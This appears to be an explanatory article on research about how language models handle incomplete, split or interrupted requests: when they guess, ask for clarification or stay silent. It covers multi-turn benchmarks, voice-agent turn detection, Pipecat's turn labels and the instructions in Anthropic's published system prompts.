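Developers can also run the check as a separate step. In *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity* (Naik, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a model first classified a question as incomplete, ambiguous or normal, rewrote it if necessary, and then answered it. This improved answers and shortened conversations, but it added calls to the model and wasn't worthwhile when the question already had enough context. Rewriting is also risky when a whole document is missing, because the model can't work out the contents and may write its guess into the question.

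### The price of asking too often

Models in these tests seldom decline to answer without good reason unless a prompt encourages them to. On most of AbstentionBench's datasets, nearly all of their refusals were justified. In Fan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrongly treated only 0.5 per cent of the complete GSM8K problems as incomplete.

Checking for missing material would interrupt more complete requests in practice than benchmarks suggest, because benchmarks contain so many incomplete questions. Of the 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts used in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 44.7 per cent had no proper answer. Suppose only 100 of every 10,000 requests to a real service lack something essential. At its rates on the word problems, GPT-4o would catch about 47 of them and needlessly question about 50 complete requests. At its rates on ToolBench with the checking prompt, it would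 catch 93 but wrongly stop about 3,800 complete requests.

Whether guessing is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of someone whose dog has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give her without mentioning her weight. Answering a question about the dog's weight would take the owner a few seconds, whereas a wrong guess could lead the owner to give several times the right dose. If the owner asked for a name for the dog instead, a developer would probably want the model to guess.

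## Requests given in pieces

Users often leave a detail out of one message and supply it in the next. For example, someone asks a chat model for a playlist, then names a singer, then adds that it should last 35 minutes. The first message is unfinished, like "Write a speech for my sister's wedding", but here the user is about to supply the rest. In experiments, models often kept using a wrong guess after the real detail arrived, even though dropping it then should have limited the harm.

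### One instruction, several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split them into pieces, which they call shards. One instruction is a school problem about Jay, who can build 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. It has five pieces:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
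2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece always gives the general aim, and the others make sense in any order. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It sees all the pieces and the conversation so far, and reveals at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fits best. Nobody tells the model under test that more pieces are coming, but if it asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the simulated user will normally tell it. Software marks every reply that contains an answer. The conversation ends when the model gets the answer right or the user has nothing left to reveal, and the best answer counts. This scoring favours the split version, because a model can have five attempts at the snowball problem instead of one.

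For comparison, the researchers also sent each instruction in a single message, once in its original wording and once as a bulleted list of the pieces. Scores on the list averaged 95 per cent of those on the original, so the rewording had little effect.

They tested 15 models from eight developers, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 conversations. The table averages the published scores, out of 100, of the models tested on each task.

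| Task | What the model had to write | Complete instruction | In pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | a Python function | 72 | 51 |
| Database | a query in the database language SQL | 88 | 36 |
| Actions | calls to software tools | 90 | 51 |
| Maths | the answer to a word problem | 87 | 60 |
| Captions | a sentence describing a table | 36 | 24 |
| Summary | a summary of about 20 documents | 22 | 14 |

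Models scored 39 per cent lower on average when a request was given in pieces. Stronger models lost about as much as weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by about 36 per cent and the smallest Llama's by about 38. Reasoning models did no better, as o3 lost 36 per cent and DeepSeek R1 lost 39.

### Lower ability or lower reliability?

Each model had ten conversations about each instruction, so the researchers could see how much its results varied. If the scores in N conversations are S₁ to S_N, they define

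average performance = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does when a conversation goes well, and unreliability is the gap in performance between good and bad conversations. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16 per cent on average and raised unreliability by 112 per cent, from about 24 points to 50. Laban and colleagues conclude that models keep most of their ability but become far less dependable.

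That conclusion depends partly on the formulas. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail, so each conversation scores either 0 or 100. A model that succeeds in two to eight of its ten conversations then gets 100 for aptitude and 100 for unreliability. If its success rate fell from 95 per cent to 50, nearly all of the loss would appear as unreliability. The result is good evidence that models could still solve most of the split problems some of the time. But "less reliable" here includes failing half the time at something the model used to get right, which is worse than the phrase may suggest.

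In a smaller test with 31 instructions, splitting a request into just two messages raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 points to 49. Splitting it into eight raised it to 71.

Lowering the temperature helped much less when instructions were split across messages than when they came in a single message. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 18 points to 3, but on split instructions it was still about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Models can vary slightly even at temperature zero, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

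### How an early guess survives

Suppose a model answers Jay's first message immediately, by guessing the missing numbers, and revises its answer as each piece arrives.

| New piece | What the model does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long until Jay is ready? | assumes 40 snowballs at 40 an hour | 1 hour |
| The fight is with his sister | assumes she needs 40 too | 2 hours |
| He makes 20 an hour | 80 ÷ 20 | 4 hours |
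| He wants 60 in total | takes this as Jay's share and doubles it: 120 ÷ 20 | 6 hours |
| Two melt every 15 minutes | 120 ÷ (20 − 8) | 10 hours |

The right answer is 60 ÷ (20 − 8) = 5 hours. By the last message the model has every fact it needs, and it accounts for the melting correctly, but its answer is twice as large because it includes snowballs for the sister, which the user never said she needed.

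The model processes the whole conversation before each reply, including its own earlier messages. That text now includes its guess about the sister alongside the details the user gave, and nothing labels it as a guess. When the user says something that conflicts with the guess, the model has to determine which statement to discard.

This example is invented, but a real conversation in the study went wrong in a similar way. The user wanted a calorie total, and Llama 3.1 8B began by describing four pastries unrelated to the problem. It incorporated the user's later details but also kept updating the ones it had made up. Its final answer gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone, which was only half of the calculation.

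Conversations in which the model answered early also tended to end badly. Laban and colleagues grouped the code and maths conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. (In the other four tasks, models usually attempted one straight away.)

| First attempt at an answer | Average final score |
|---|---|
| first fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| second fifth | 40.5 |
| third fifth | 51.7 |
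| fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| last fifth | 64.4 |

The trend doesn't hold throughout for every model. For example, R1 dropped from 66 to 50 between the last two groups, while GPT-4o rose from 66 to 90. The table also doesn't prove that answering early caused the low scores, because some problems may be both harder to solve and more likely to get early answers. A correct answer also ends the conversation, so if the researchers measured timing against the conversation's actual length, a correct first attempt would always count as late.

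Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers ended a split conversation with one more message that repeated everything the user had said. GPT-4o's average score on code, database, actions and maths tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. But when the model received the pieces as a list at the start of a new conversation, it scored 90.9. It had essentially the same information both times, so the old conversation seems to have lowered its score by about 14 points.

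GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German text into English about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. A new sentence seldom changes the translation of an earlier one, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer to Jay's problem.

In the summary task, where documents arrived over several messages, models also neglected the ones in the middle. By the eighth message, 20 per cent of their citations were to the newest documents, 13 per cent to those from the first message and only 8 per cent to those from the second.

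### Why not just ask?

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues from Microsoft and the University of Maryland suggest in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) that models answer too soon because of how people rate their replies in post-training. They point out that raters usually judge one reply to one message. A clarifying question looks unhelpful because its benefit comes only after the user answers it, while a long reply that guesses or covers several possibilities looks more helpful. Raters also have to imagine what the user wanted, which may differ from what real users want.

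This is a plausible account of how the behavior began, but the researchers offer it as a conjecture. They didn't test it by comparing a model trained on ratings of single replies with one trained on ratings of whole conversations. They did show that GPT-4 usually answered directly even when a request lacked important details.

They also used a classifier built on GPT-4 to estimate how common such requests are. It flagged more than 23 per cent of 600 real queries as lacking something essential. The true figure could be much higher. In a test on artificial queries that gave at most one of the four details needed, the classifier labelled only 14 per cent as severely incomplete.

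Later experiments show that training can change the habit. *Curriculum RL* rewards models in stages of increasing difficulty. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) used it to reward both correct answers and justified decisions not to answer yet. Performance on split instructions rose from 62.6 to 75.1 per cent, and justified abstention from 33.5 to 73.4 per cent. This is what one would expect if earlier training had rewarded the wrong thing, though it doesn't establish where the habit came from.

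### Warning the model that more is coming

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its system prompt. For the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not give all the information at once, and that "you can ask for clarifications if needed".

| Task | No warning | With warning |
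|---|---|---|
| Code | 61.3 | 68.0 |
| Database | 42.3 | 45.2 |
| Maths | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| Actions | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| Average | 59.1 | 60.2 |

The warning helped with code and hurt with actions, and on average it made almost no difference. To compare it with other remedies, we can calculate the share of the loss that each one recovered:

(score with the remedy − score in pieces) / (score with complete instruction − score in pieces)

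GPT-4o scored 93.0 on these four tasks with complete instructions, so the warning, which raised its score from 59.1 to 60.2, recovered about 3 per cent of the loss. Repeating all the user's messages at the end recovered 52 per cent, but this is hard to do in practice because it requires knowing which message will be the last. Repeating all the earlier messages each time the user sent a new one avoids that problem, and it recovered 18 per cent.

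The warning allowed the model to ask questions but didn't tell it to hold back an answer. Herlihy and colleagues had already found that wording matters. GPT-4 behaved much as before when they told it to ask itself whether it had enough information. It asked far more often, and gave better film recommendations, when they told it to ask about important factors the user hadn't specified and otherwise to answer directly. Their test was easier, though, because the simulated user answered every relevant question, so one round of questions could bring out everything the model needed. Jay's details arrive one message at a time, so the model has to hold back repeatedly.

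A firmer rule also did badly with instructions split across messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used the system prompt to tell five small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) not to answer until they had all the information. They also tried having each model first assess whether it was ready to answer, and having a separate check decide this. None of these methods helped much, and some made the results worse. A larger model might follow the rule better.

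Any such rule also requires the model to recognise when a request is complete, which can be difficult even for the people who write the tests. *Knowing When Not to Answer* generated 504 conversations with split requests and labelled each turn by whether the model had enough to answer. Eight people then checked the set and found that the list of necessary details often wrongly included ones that only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. Jay's sister is a similar case, because the model doesn't need to hear who he was fighting before it answers.

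### Has the model misunderstood the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree that the main problem is unreliability. They think the model can still do the task but has misunderstood which task the user wants. If C is the conversation so far, I is what the user might want and R is a reply, they write

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

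where the sum covers everything the user might want. P(R | I) describes how the model carries out a known request, and P(I | C) describes how well it infers the request from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that splitting an instruction mostly harms the inference. People leave things out and have their own ways of putting things, so the model falls back on what an average user would mean. If it guesses wrongly and the user simply adds another detail, it may take the lack of complaint as approval.

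Their solution puts another model, which they call a mediator, between the user and the assistant:

1. The mediator reads the whole conversation and rewrites the request as one complete message in the user's voice.
2. The assistant receives only the rewritten request and answers it.

The mediator follows a short list of rules. Another model writes them by comparing conversations that failed with complete versions of the same instructions that succeeded, using five examples per task. One rule is to collect the facts the user gave and ignore the assistant's speculation. In Jay's case, the mediator should keep the 60 snowballs and leave out his sister's.

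Liu and colleagues tested this on the code, database, actions and maths tasks.

| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

GPT-5.2's average on complete instructions is reported as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1. The original finding also holds for the newer models in the table. GPT-5.2, which is about a year old, lost more than GPT-4o-mini, and DeepSeek's reasoning model lost about a third of its score.

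Rewriting clearly works, but this doesn't show that the models had misunderstood the user. Rewriting also removes the assistant's old guesses from the text it reads, which may be enough to explain the improvement. The bulleted list in Laban and colleagues' study removed those guesses too, without anyone interpreting what the user meant, and GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 with it on the same four tasks, about ten points more than with the mediator. The two teams' methods differ in some details, such as the order of the pieces, but the comparison suggests that removing the old guesses matters more than interpreting the request.

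Liu and colleagues go further and argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to infer what the user wants. That information is missing after Jay's first message, but the benchmark guarantees that the user has supplied all of it by the last one.

Chen and colleagues also report results that count against the claim about training. They first trained five models on sample conversations in which the assistant waits or asks until it has enough information. They then gave one copy of each model all the pieces of a request in a single list, and gave another copy the pieces over several messages, along with its own replies. They trained the second copy to make its predictions for the final answer more like the first's. This recovered between 75 and 100 per cent of the performance the models had lost on maths,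 without using any history of the user's habits.

The two stages also help to show how much of the drop in score comes from answering too soon. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.5 with the list and 44.7 in pieces. Learning to wait raised the second score to 55.6, and the self-teaching then raised it to 71.7. So about 40 per cent of the improvement came from learning to wait, and the rest from learning to use the details properly once they had all arrived.

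The mismatch account may fit real users better than it fits this benchmark. The simulated user is terse and cooperative, and is instructed never to ask questions. A real person might help by objecting as soon as the model mentioned 80 snowballs, or might make things harder by changing their mind halfway through. Laban and colleagues expect models to do worse with real people than in their simulations, but they haven't tested this.

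When a conversation has already gone wrong, they recommend that the user ask the model to list everything the user has told it, then paste that list into a new chat. It would be sensible to read the list first, in case the model has included one of its own guesses.

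## Assistants that must wait or stay silent

Some unfinished messages need no reply yet. Someone who says "Hold on, let me find the letter" wants the assistant to wait, and so does someone who stops for breath in the middle of a question.

Chatbots often reply when they should stay silent. *Teaching AI When to Stay Silent* (2026), a developer's introduction to a program called Shrug, describes bots that respond to a "lol" in a group chat with a full paragraph. In *Bot continues conversation even when the user does not say anything*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a voice model exchanged greetings with a user and then kept talking after the user went quiet. It asked what they would like to chat about, then said in Chinese that it had just heard Chinese and would continue in that language. Perhaps the software mistook background noise for speech, and the model guessed what the noise meant.

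### Did training leave out silence?

In *The Silence of the LLaMbs* (2026), a blog post written after feedback from an interpretability engineer, a developer argues that models can't stay silent because their training data contains no empty replies. The developer guarantees this, but outsiders can't check it for commercial models, whose makers keep the data private.

The post-training format makes the idea plausible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, includes a chat template that enforces strict alternation between user and assistant. But the template checks only whose turn it is, and an assistant message can consist of just an end-of-turn token. Whether a model learns to be silent therefore depends on the training examples.

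Claude sometimes sends an empty reply. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, this typically happens after Claude has used a tool and judges that its turn is over. Developers can also cause it by accident if they add user text after every tool result, because Claude picks up the pattern and ends its turn so that the user can speak. In these cases Claude has usually just used a tool, so they don't show that it would stay silent after an unfinished question.

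A newer voice model has come closer to that. MindStudio, a software company, describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a developer told GPT Realtime 2 to stay quiet until it heard a certain phrase, and it did. This is a single demonstration by the model's maker, but it is some evidence that models can stay silent when told to.

Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) tested the training explanation more directly in *When2Speak*. They had an older OpenAI model write 16,000 group conversations between an AI assistant and two to six people, marking the turns on which the assistant should stay silent. They then gave other models a system prompt that asked for restraint and told them to output "<" to speak or ">" to stay silent. Finally, they trained the models on part of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often each model spoke when it should have stayed silent.

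| Model | System prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.5% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 3.6% |

Training on examples of silence clearly helped, as the developer's explanation predicts. But the prompt alone kept GPT-4o-mini quiet on about three-quarters of the silent turns. (Qwen3-8B's perfect score means little, because it never chose to speak at all.)

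The trained models also stayed silent too often. The assistant should speak on about 137 of every 1,000 turns in the data, so the published rates for Llama 3.1 8B work out as follows.

| Llama 3.1 8B, per 1,000 turns | Spoke when it should | Missed its chance | Spoke when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 119 | 18 | 631 |
| After training on examples | 66 | 71 | 38 |
| After further training with rewards | 112 | 25 | 196 |

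The rewards reduced the model's excessive caution, as intended, but it interrupted five times as often. A developer choosing between the last two rows has to decide whether excessive caution or interrupting is the worse mistake. The right answers are also debatable, since a single model labeled when an assistant should join in. Most of the turns where the assistant should stay silent are ordinary remarks between people, so the results may not apply to a user who has broken off mid-sentence.

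### When has a speaker finished?

A voice assistant has no equivalent of the send button in a text chat, so software has to decide from a pause whether the speaker has finished.

The simplest method is voice activity detection, which sorts incoming sound into speech and silence. When the silence has lasted long enough, the software ends the turn and calls the model. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes this as the default for spoken conversations in the company's API and gives an example with a 500-millisecond wait. Developers can change the length of the wait and how loud a sound must be to count as speech.

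A second method adds a model that estimates whether the turn is complete. Some of these models use the words. LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, introduced an early one in *Using a transformer to improve end of turn detection*. It was a small language model that read the last four turns of the conversation and predicted whether the user had finished. Other models use sound, which carries clues such as a falling pitch or a drawn-out last syllable. For example, Voice Activity Projection (VAP) learns from recordings to predict who will be speaking over the next moments.

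The software then turns the estimate into a waiting time. LiveKit uses two settings, a minimum delay for turns that seem complete and a maximum delay for those that don't. OpenAI's "semantic" mode bases the wait on the probability that the user has finished, so it waits longer after a sentence that trails off in "ummm" than after a definite statement.

OpenAI also offers an "eagerness" setting, which limits that wait. According to *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection.SemanticVad*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, the maximum is 8 seconds at low eagerness, 4 at medium and 2 at high, and the default is equivalent to medium. Low eagerness gives a hesitant speaker more time, but someone who has finished speaking may also wait 8 seconds for an answer if their last sentence sounded odd.

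### Interruptions and delays

*TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 systems on recordings of English conversations between pairs of voice actors. Three people labelled each recording, so the researchers could distinguish the end of a turn from a pause after which the same person went on. The table shows five of the systems.

| System | Pauses mistaken for the end | Real ends detected | Median delay |
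|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, silence only | 52.5% | 95.5% | 0.28 s |
| OpenAI, semantic | 1.8% | 30.3% | 0.79 s |
| Smart Turn v3 | 4.7% | 75.2% | 1.02 s |
| VAP | 5.5% | 84.5% | 0.37 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 2.2% | 65.7% | 1.23 s |

OpenAI's silence detector would have interrupted at about half of the pauses, while its semantic mode hardly ever interrupted but missed most of the real endings. Some of those misses may only have been late detections, though users would still notice the delay. Jiang and colleagues counted a detection as missed if it came more than 3 seconds after the end, and the semantic mode can wait for 4 seconds at its default eagerness.

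VAP had the best balance, though it probably benefited from training on similar recordings. Gemini's delay looks worse than it is because it includes the time to produce a reply and send it over the network.

The people in the recordings were much faster. Excluding interruptions, their median response began 151 milliseconds before the other person had finished. They must have been predicting the end of the turn, which a silence timer can't do. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of complete voice agents, relaxes its time limits because none of the agents it evaluated could match the usual human gap of about 200 milliseconds.

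Voice agents that can use tools may also act too soon. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested them on speech with hesitations and corrections. GPT-Realtime interrupted the user in 13.5 per cent of turns, Grok in 25.5 per cent and Ultravox in 47.9 per cent. But Grok was the most likely to use a tool before the user had finished, at 41.6 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent for Ultravox and 10.8 per cent for GPT-Realtime. It often did this silently. Acting early saves time if the tool looks up a train, but it could be expensive if the tool books one and the user then corrects the day.

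### A pause in the middle of a question

Suppose a parent says "How much ibuprofen can I give my", pauses for 0.9 seconds, and finishes with "six-year-old?" The table compares three rules for when to reply.

| Rule | During the pause | Delay after "six-year-old?" |
|---|---|---|
| Reply after 0.5 s of silence | interrupts | 0.5 s |
| Reply after 1.4 s of silence | waits | 1.4 s |
| Reply after 0.3 s if the words seem complete, otherwise after 2 s | waits | 0.3 s |

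The third rule handles the pause after "can I give my" because those words are obviously unfinished. But suppose the parent asks the whole question, pauses for 0.9 seconds, and then adds, "She had some an hour ago." The words before the pause form a complete question, so the assistant interrupts after 0.3 seconds, before the parent can mention the earlier dose. With the slow timer, it would have waited.

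Pauses like the second one are common enough to remove much of the benefit. In *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) studied six video calls in Turkish, with 578 ends of turns and 633 pauses within turns. The median pause lasted half a second. A half-second timer would have interrupted 297 of the pauses (47 per cent), not far from the result for OpenAI's silence detector in English. Keeping interruptions to 10 per cent required a delay of 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn.

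They then simulated a rule like the third one, using a language model trained on Turkish conversations. If the software waits X seconds when the model considers a turn complete and Y seconds otherwise, and the model recognises a share r of the finished turns, then

average delay = r × X + (1 − r) × Y

With r = 0.75, X = 0.3 and Y = 2, the average would be about 0.73 seconds. The Turkish model did far worse, shortening the delay by only 0.097 seconds, to about 1.28, at the same 10 per cent interruption rate. For a conversation in which the user takes 20 turns, with about 22 pauses, the results are roughly as follows.

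| Rule | Interruptions | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s timer | 10 | 10 s |
| 1.38 s timer | 2 | 28 s |
| Timer and language model | 2 | 26 s |

Bayrak and colleagues think this is partly because Turkish puts the verb last. Once the verb arrives, the clause is complete, so a speaker who pauses there before continuing looks just like one who has finished. Their model scored 0.63 on a measure where chance scores 0.48. Simple timing clues, such as how long the person had been speaking, did about as well, and combining the two did better than either alone. The study had only six speakers, who were talking to each other rather than to a machine, so the exact figures may not hold for voice assistants.

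### Asking the model to label the turn

The language model that writes the replies can also judge whether the user has finished. *Filter Incomplete User Turns* describes how Pipecat, an open-source framework for voice agents, does this. Pipecat adds instructions to the system prompt that tell the model to begin every response with one of three symbols.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the user |
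|---|---|---|
| ● | complete | "I'd go to Japan because I love the culture and food." |
| ◐ | cut off, likely to continue soon | "I'd go to Japan because I love" |
| ○ | needs time to think | "That's a good question. Let me think..." |

The surrounding code then acts on the label:

1. A Pipecat agent normally uses voice activity detection and the Smart Turn model to decide that the user has stopped talking. The code then calls the language model.
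2. The code holds back the model's text until it finds a label.
3. After ●, it removes the label and sends the rest to be spoken.
4. After ◐ or ○, it discards anything else the model writes and starts a timer, for 5 seconds or 10. If the user speaks again, the code cancels the timer.
5. If the timer runs out, the code tells the model to encourage the user, for example with "Go ahead, I'm listening."

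The instructions in Pipecat's source code tell the model to check whether it has enough information to respond meaningfully. They note that a sentence can be grammatically complete without completing the user's turn, as in "That's a really good question." In one example, the user says only "I need help with", and the model should wait. In another, the user asks for help booking a flight to New York next week, and the model should treat the turn as complete and start collecting the missing details, including the day and departure airport. So the label separates users who are still talking from users who have finished but left something out, and only the second group gets a clarifying question.

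The labels can't help if the parent pauses between asking a complete question and mentioning the earlier dose. The model would reasonably choose ●, and the parent would have to interrupt its answer.

If the model instead wrongly marks a finished turn as cut off, the user waits 5 seconds and then hears an invitation to continue. Even a 5 per cent error rate on finished turns would add an average of 0.25 seconds per turn, more than twice the time the Turkish language model saved.

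If the model omits the label despite its instructions, Pipecat logs a warning and speaks the text anyway, so a missing label can cause an interruption but not a lost answer. Tool calls are a bigger risk. In one 2026 version of the source code, a tool call counts as a sign that the turn is complete, even without a label, and the code that discards text does not stop the call. The label might prevent an agent from talking over "Cancel my order, unless", but if the model calls the cancellation tool immediately, the order is still cancelled.

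Pipecat's more recent documentation describes a separate classifier for models that don't follow the labelling instructions well. It also notes that the labels don't work with speech-to-speech services, such as OpenAI's Realtime API and Gemini Live. Pipecat does not seem to have published figures on how often models choose the right label.

### A reply that means silence

In its guide to prompting voice models, OpenAI says that voice agents "tend to respond by default" and recommends giving the model a tool called `wait_for_user`. The model calls this tool, which performs no action, when the latest audio is silence, background noise, a television or a conversation with somebody else, and the turn ends without a spoken reply. The suggested system prompt also forbids phrases such as "I'm here" and "Take your time", which a model might say instead of staying silent.

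A do-nothing tool may work better than an instruction to say nothing, because a model can leave its reply empty only by choosing the end-of-turn token first. If that rarely happened in training, its probability starts out tiny. Suppose the odds of an empty reply are 1 to 10,000. An instruction that makes them a thousand times better raises them only to 1 to 10, so the model will still write something in ten cases out of eleven. Models are trained extensively to call tools and follow output formats, so a tool call or a label probably starts with much better odds.

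No published experiment seems to compare the two approaches directly. Nama and colleagues gave every model a symbol for silence, but with only the system prompt to guide it, Llama 3.3 70B still spoke on three-quarters of the turns when it should have stayed silent. The symbol makes silence easier to express, but the model still has to identify when to use it.

Their results do suggest that having a label for speaking as well as one for silence helps. In a second version of the training, the models had to write either the silence symbol or the words of a reply. They missed 74 to 79 per cent of the turns on which they should have spoken, compared with about half when they could choose between two symbols. A likely reason is that replies can begin in many ways. If a model gives silence a probability of 30 per cent and divides the other 70 among "I", "That", "Actually" and a dozen other openings,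 silence can be the most likely single token even though speaking is more likely overall. Pipecat's format avoids this because every full reply starts with the same symbol.

OpenAI's guide limits the waiting tool to sounds that aren't meant for the assistant. When a user says "Check order three one" and the audio cuts out, the model is supposed to say that it heard only part of the number and ask for it again, rather than look up order 31. Pipecat's instructions would probably have the model wait 5 seconds first. Asking right away is better if the microphone failed but worse if the user is still reading out the number, and the words alone don't show which happened.

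Developers can also use something other than the model that writes the replies to decide whether to reply. Shrug is a separate model that decides only whether a message deserves an answer. Pipecat handles one easy case with ordinary code. By default, the agent stays quiet if a user turn contains no words and the agent had already finished speaking. That rule would have stopped the bot on OpenAI's forum from answering a silent user, unless the speech recogniser had turned the noise into words.

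## What makers' system prompts say, and how far models obey them

The companies that make chat models also have to decide when a model should answer, ask or wait, and some of them write the decision into a system prompt. Anthropic's prompts are the easiest to study. Willison (April 2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products, in an archive that goes back to July 2024. The prompts in Anthropic's *System Prompts* apply to the Claude website and mobile apps but not to the API, so developers who use the API get none of these instructions.

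### Answer first, then ask

In August 2025, Anthropic told Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 to avoid asking more than one question per reply, but did not tell them whether to answer an unclear message before asking about it. In the September 29 prompt for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic told Claude to do its best to address a query, "even if ambiguous, before asking for clarification or additional information". A shorter version of that sentence was still in Anthropic's prompts in November 2026.

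The Opus 4.7 prompt of April 16, 2026 went further, with a new section called "acting_vs_clarifying". In it, Anthropic wrote that when a request leaves out minor details, people typically want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Anthropic told Claude to ask at the outset only if it couldn't answer without the missing information, and gave the example of a message that mentions an attachment that isn't there. If a tool such as search or a calendar could supply the information, Claude was to try it before asking the user.

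The section is missing from Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), dated May 28. (Anthropic publishes these pages in several languages but leaves the prompts in English.) According to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the company also removed it from Opus 4.7's prompt on October 30. Anthropic may just have been saving space, since the October prompt also shortens many other passages and keeps the advice about tools under another heading. Willison suggests that Anthropic drops some lines because a new model no longer misbehaves in the same way, but that can't explain a change to an existing model's prompt.

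Anthropic also changed a line about missing material. In February 2026, it reminded Sonnet 4.6 that a user might have forgotten to upload an image. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), from June 9, widened this from images to files. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that Opus 5 had the wider version from its release, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has the same sentence in October and November.

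| Prompt | Unclear request | Missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, August 5, 2025 | at most one question per reply | no specific line |
| Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | address it before asking | no specific line |
| Sonnet 4.6, February 17, 2026 | address it before asking | check for the image |
| Opus 4.7, April 16, 2026 | attempt it if only minor details are missing | check for the image; ask if an attachment is missing |
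| Opus 4.8, May 28, 2026 | address it before asking | check for the image |
| Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | address it before asking | check for the file |
| Opus 5, July 24, 2026 | address it before asking | check for the file |
| Opus 5, October 30, 2026 | address it before asking, except for some questions about children's medicine | check for the file |

Anthropic therefore wants Claude to guess sometimes. If someone asks for a speech for their sister's wedding, Claude is supposed to write one and ask about the sister afterwards. It is also supposed to notice when someone asks for a summary of a report they haven't attached. These prompts contain no instruction for messages that break off in the middle, so Claude has to treat them as ambiguous queries or rely on its training.

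### A rule for children's medicine

The October prompts for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 contain one clear instruction to ask first. When someone asks for a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine without giving the child's age or weight, Claude should ask for both, then look for the product's label. If it can't find the label, it should not give a number from memory and should refer the person to the packaging, a pharmacist or a doctor.

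This exception is sensible, but it wouldn't cover "How much ibuprofen can I give my". It applies only when the person "explicitly says the medicine is for a child", and here the person stops before saying who it is for. That leaves the general instruction to address an ambiguous query before asking about it. Claude could follow it by giving the adult dose and then asking who the medicine is for, which would be fairly safe if the reply made clear that the dose was for adults, but dangerous otherwise.

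The finished question, "How much ibuprofen can I give my six-year-old?", raises a smaller problem because it gives the child's age but not the weight. Read literally, the rule requires a follow-up question only when both are missing, although the same passage explains that the dose depends on weight. I expect Claude would usually ask for the weight anyway, or at least give the label's doses by weight.

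By October 30 Anthropic had also told Opus 5 that it should "generally" not quote or paraphrase the user's messages, because this can seem rude. Quoting the last few words is the most natural way to tell someone that their message broke off. The word "generally" allows this, but an instruction about manners can still affect a reply that its writer probably wasn't thinking about.

### The case for guessing

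Anthropic's stated reason is that people typically want an attempt. Anthropic gives no figures, but the argument is good for most chats, where the user can easily correct a draft. Asking a question first delays the draft, and the question may be about something the user doesn't care about.

Whether guessing is worthwhile depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much a wrong one costs. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, a the cost to the user of answering a question, and w the cost of a wrong guess. Guessing is cheaper on average when

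(1 − p) × w < a

or, put another way, when p > 1 − a / w.

If a user needs 10 seconds to answer a question and 40 seconds to read and correct a bad draft, the model should guess rather than ask when it has more than a 75 per cent chance of being right. If a wrong guess would take the user an hour to fix, that threshold rises to 99.7 per cent.

The April section of the Opus 4.7 prompt dealt mainly with p. Claude was to ask first when it had no way of answering, since a guess would then almost certainly be wrong. The word "minor" is the only hint that w matters. The section gave no direct guidance about a request that Claude could easily carry out and would probably get right, but where a misunderstanding would have serious consequences.

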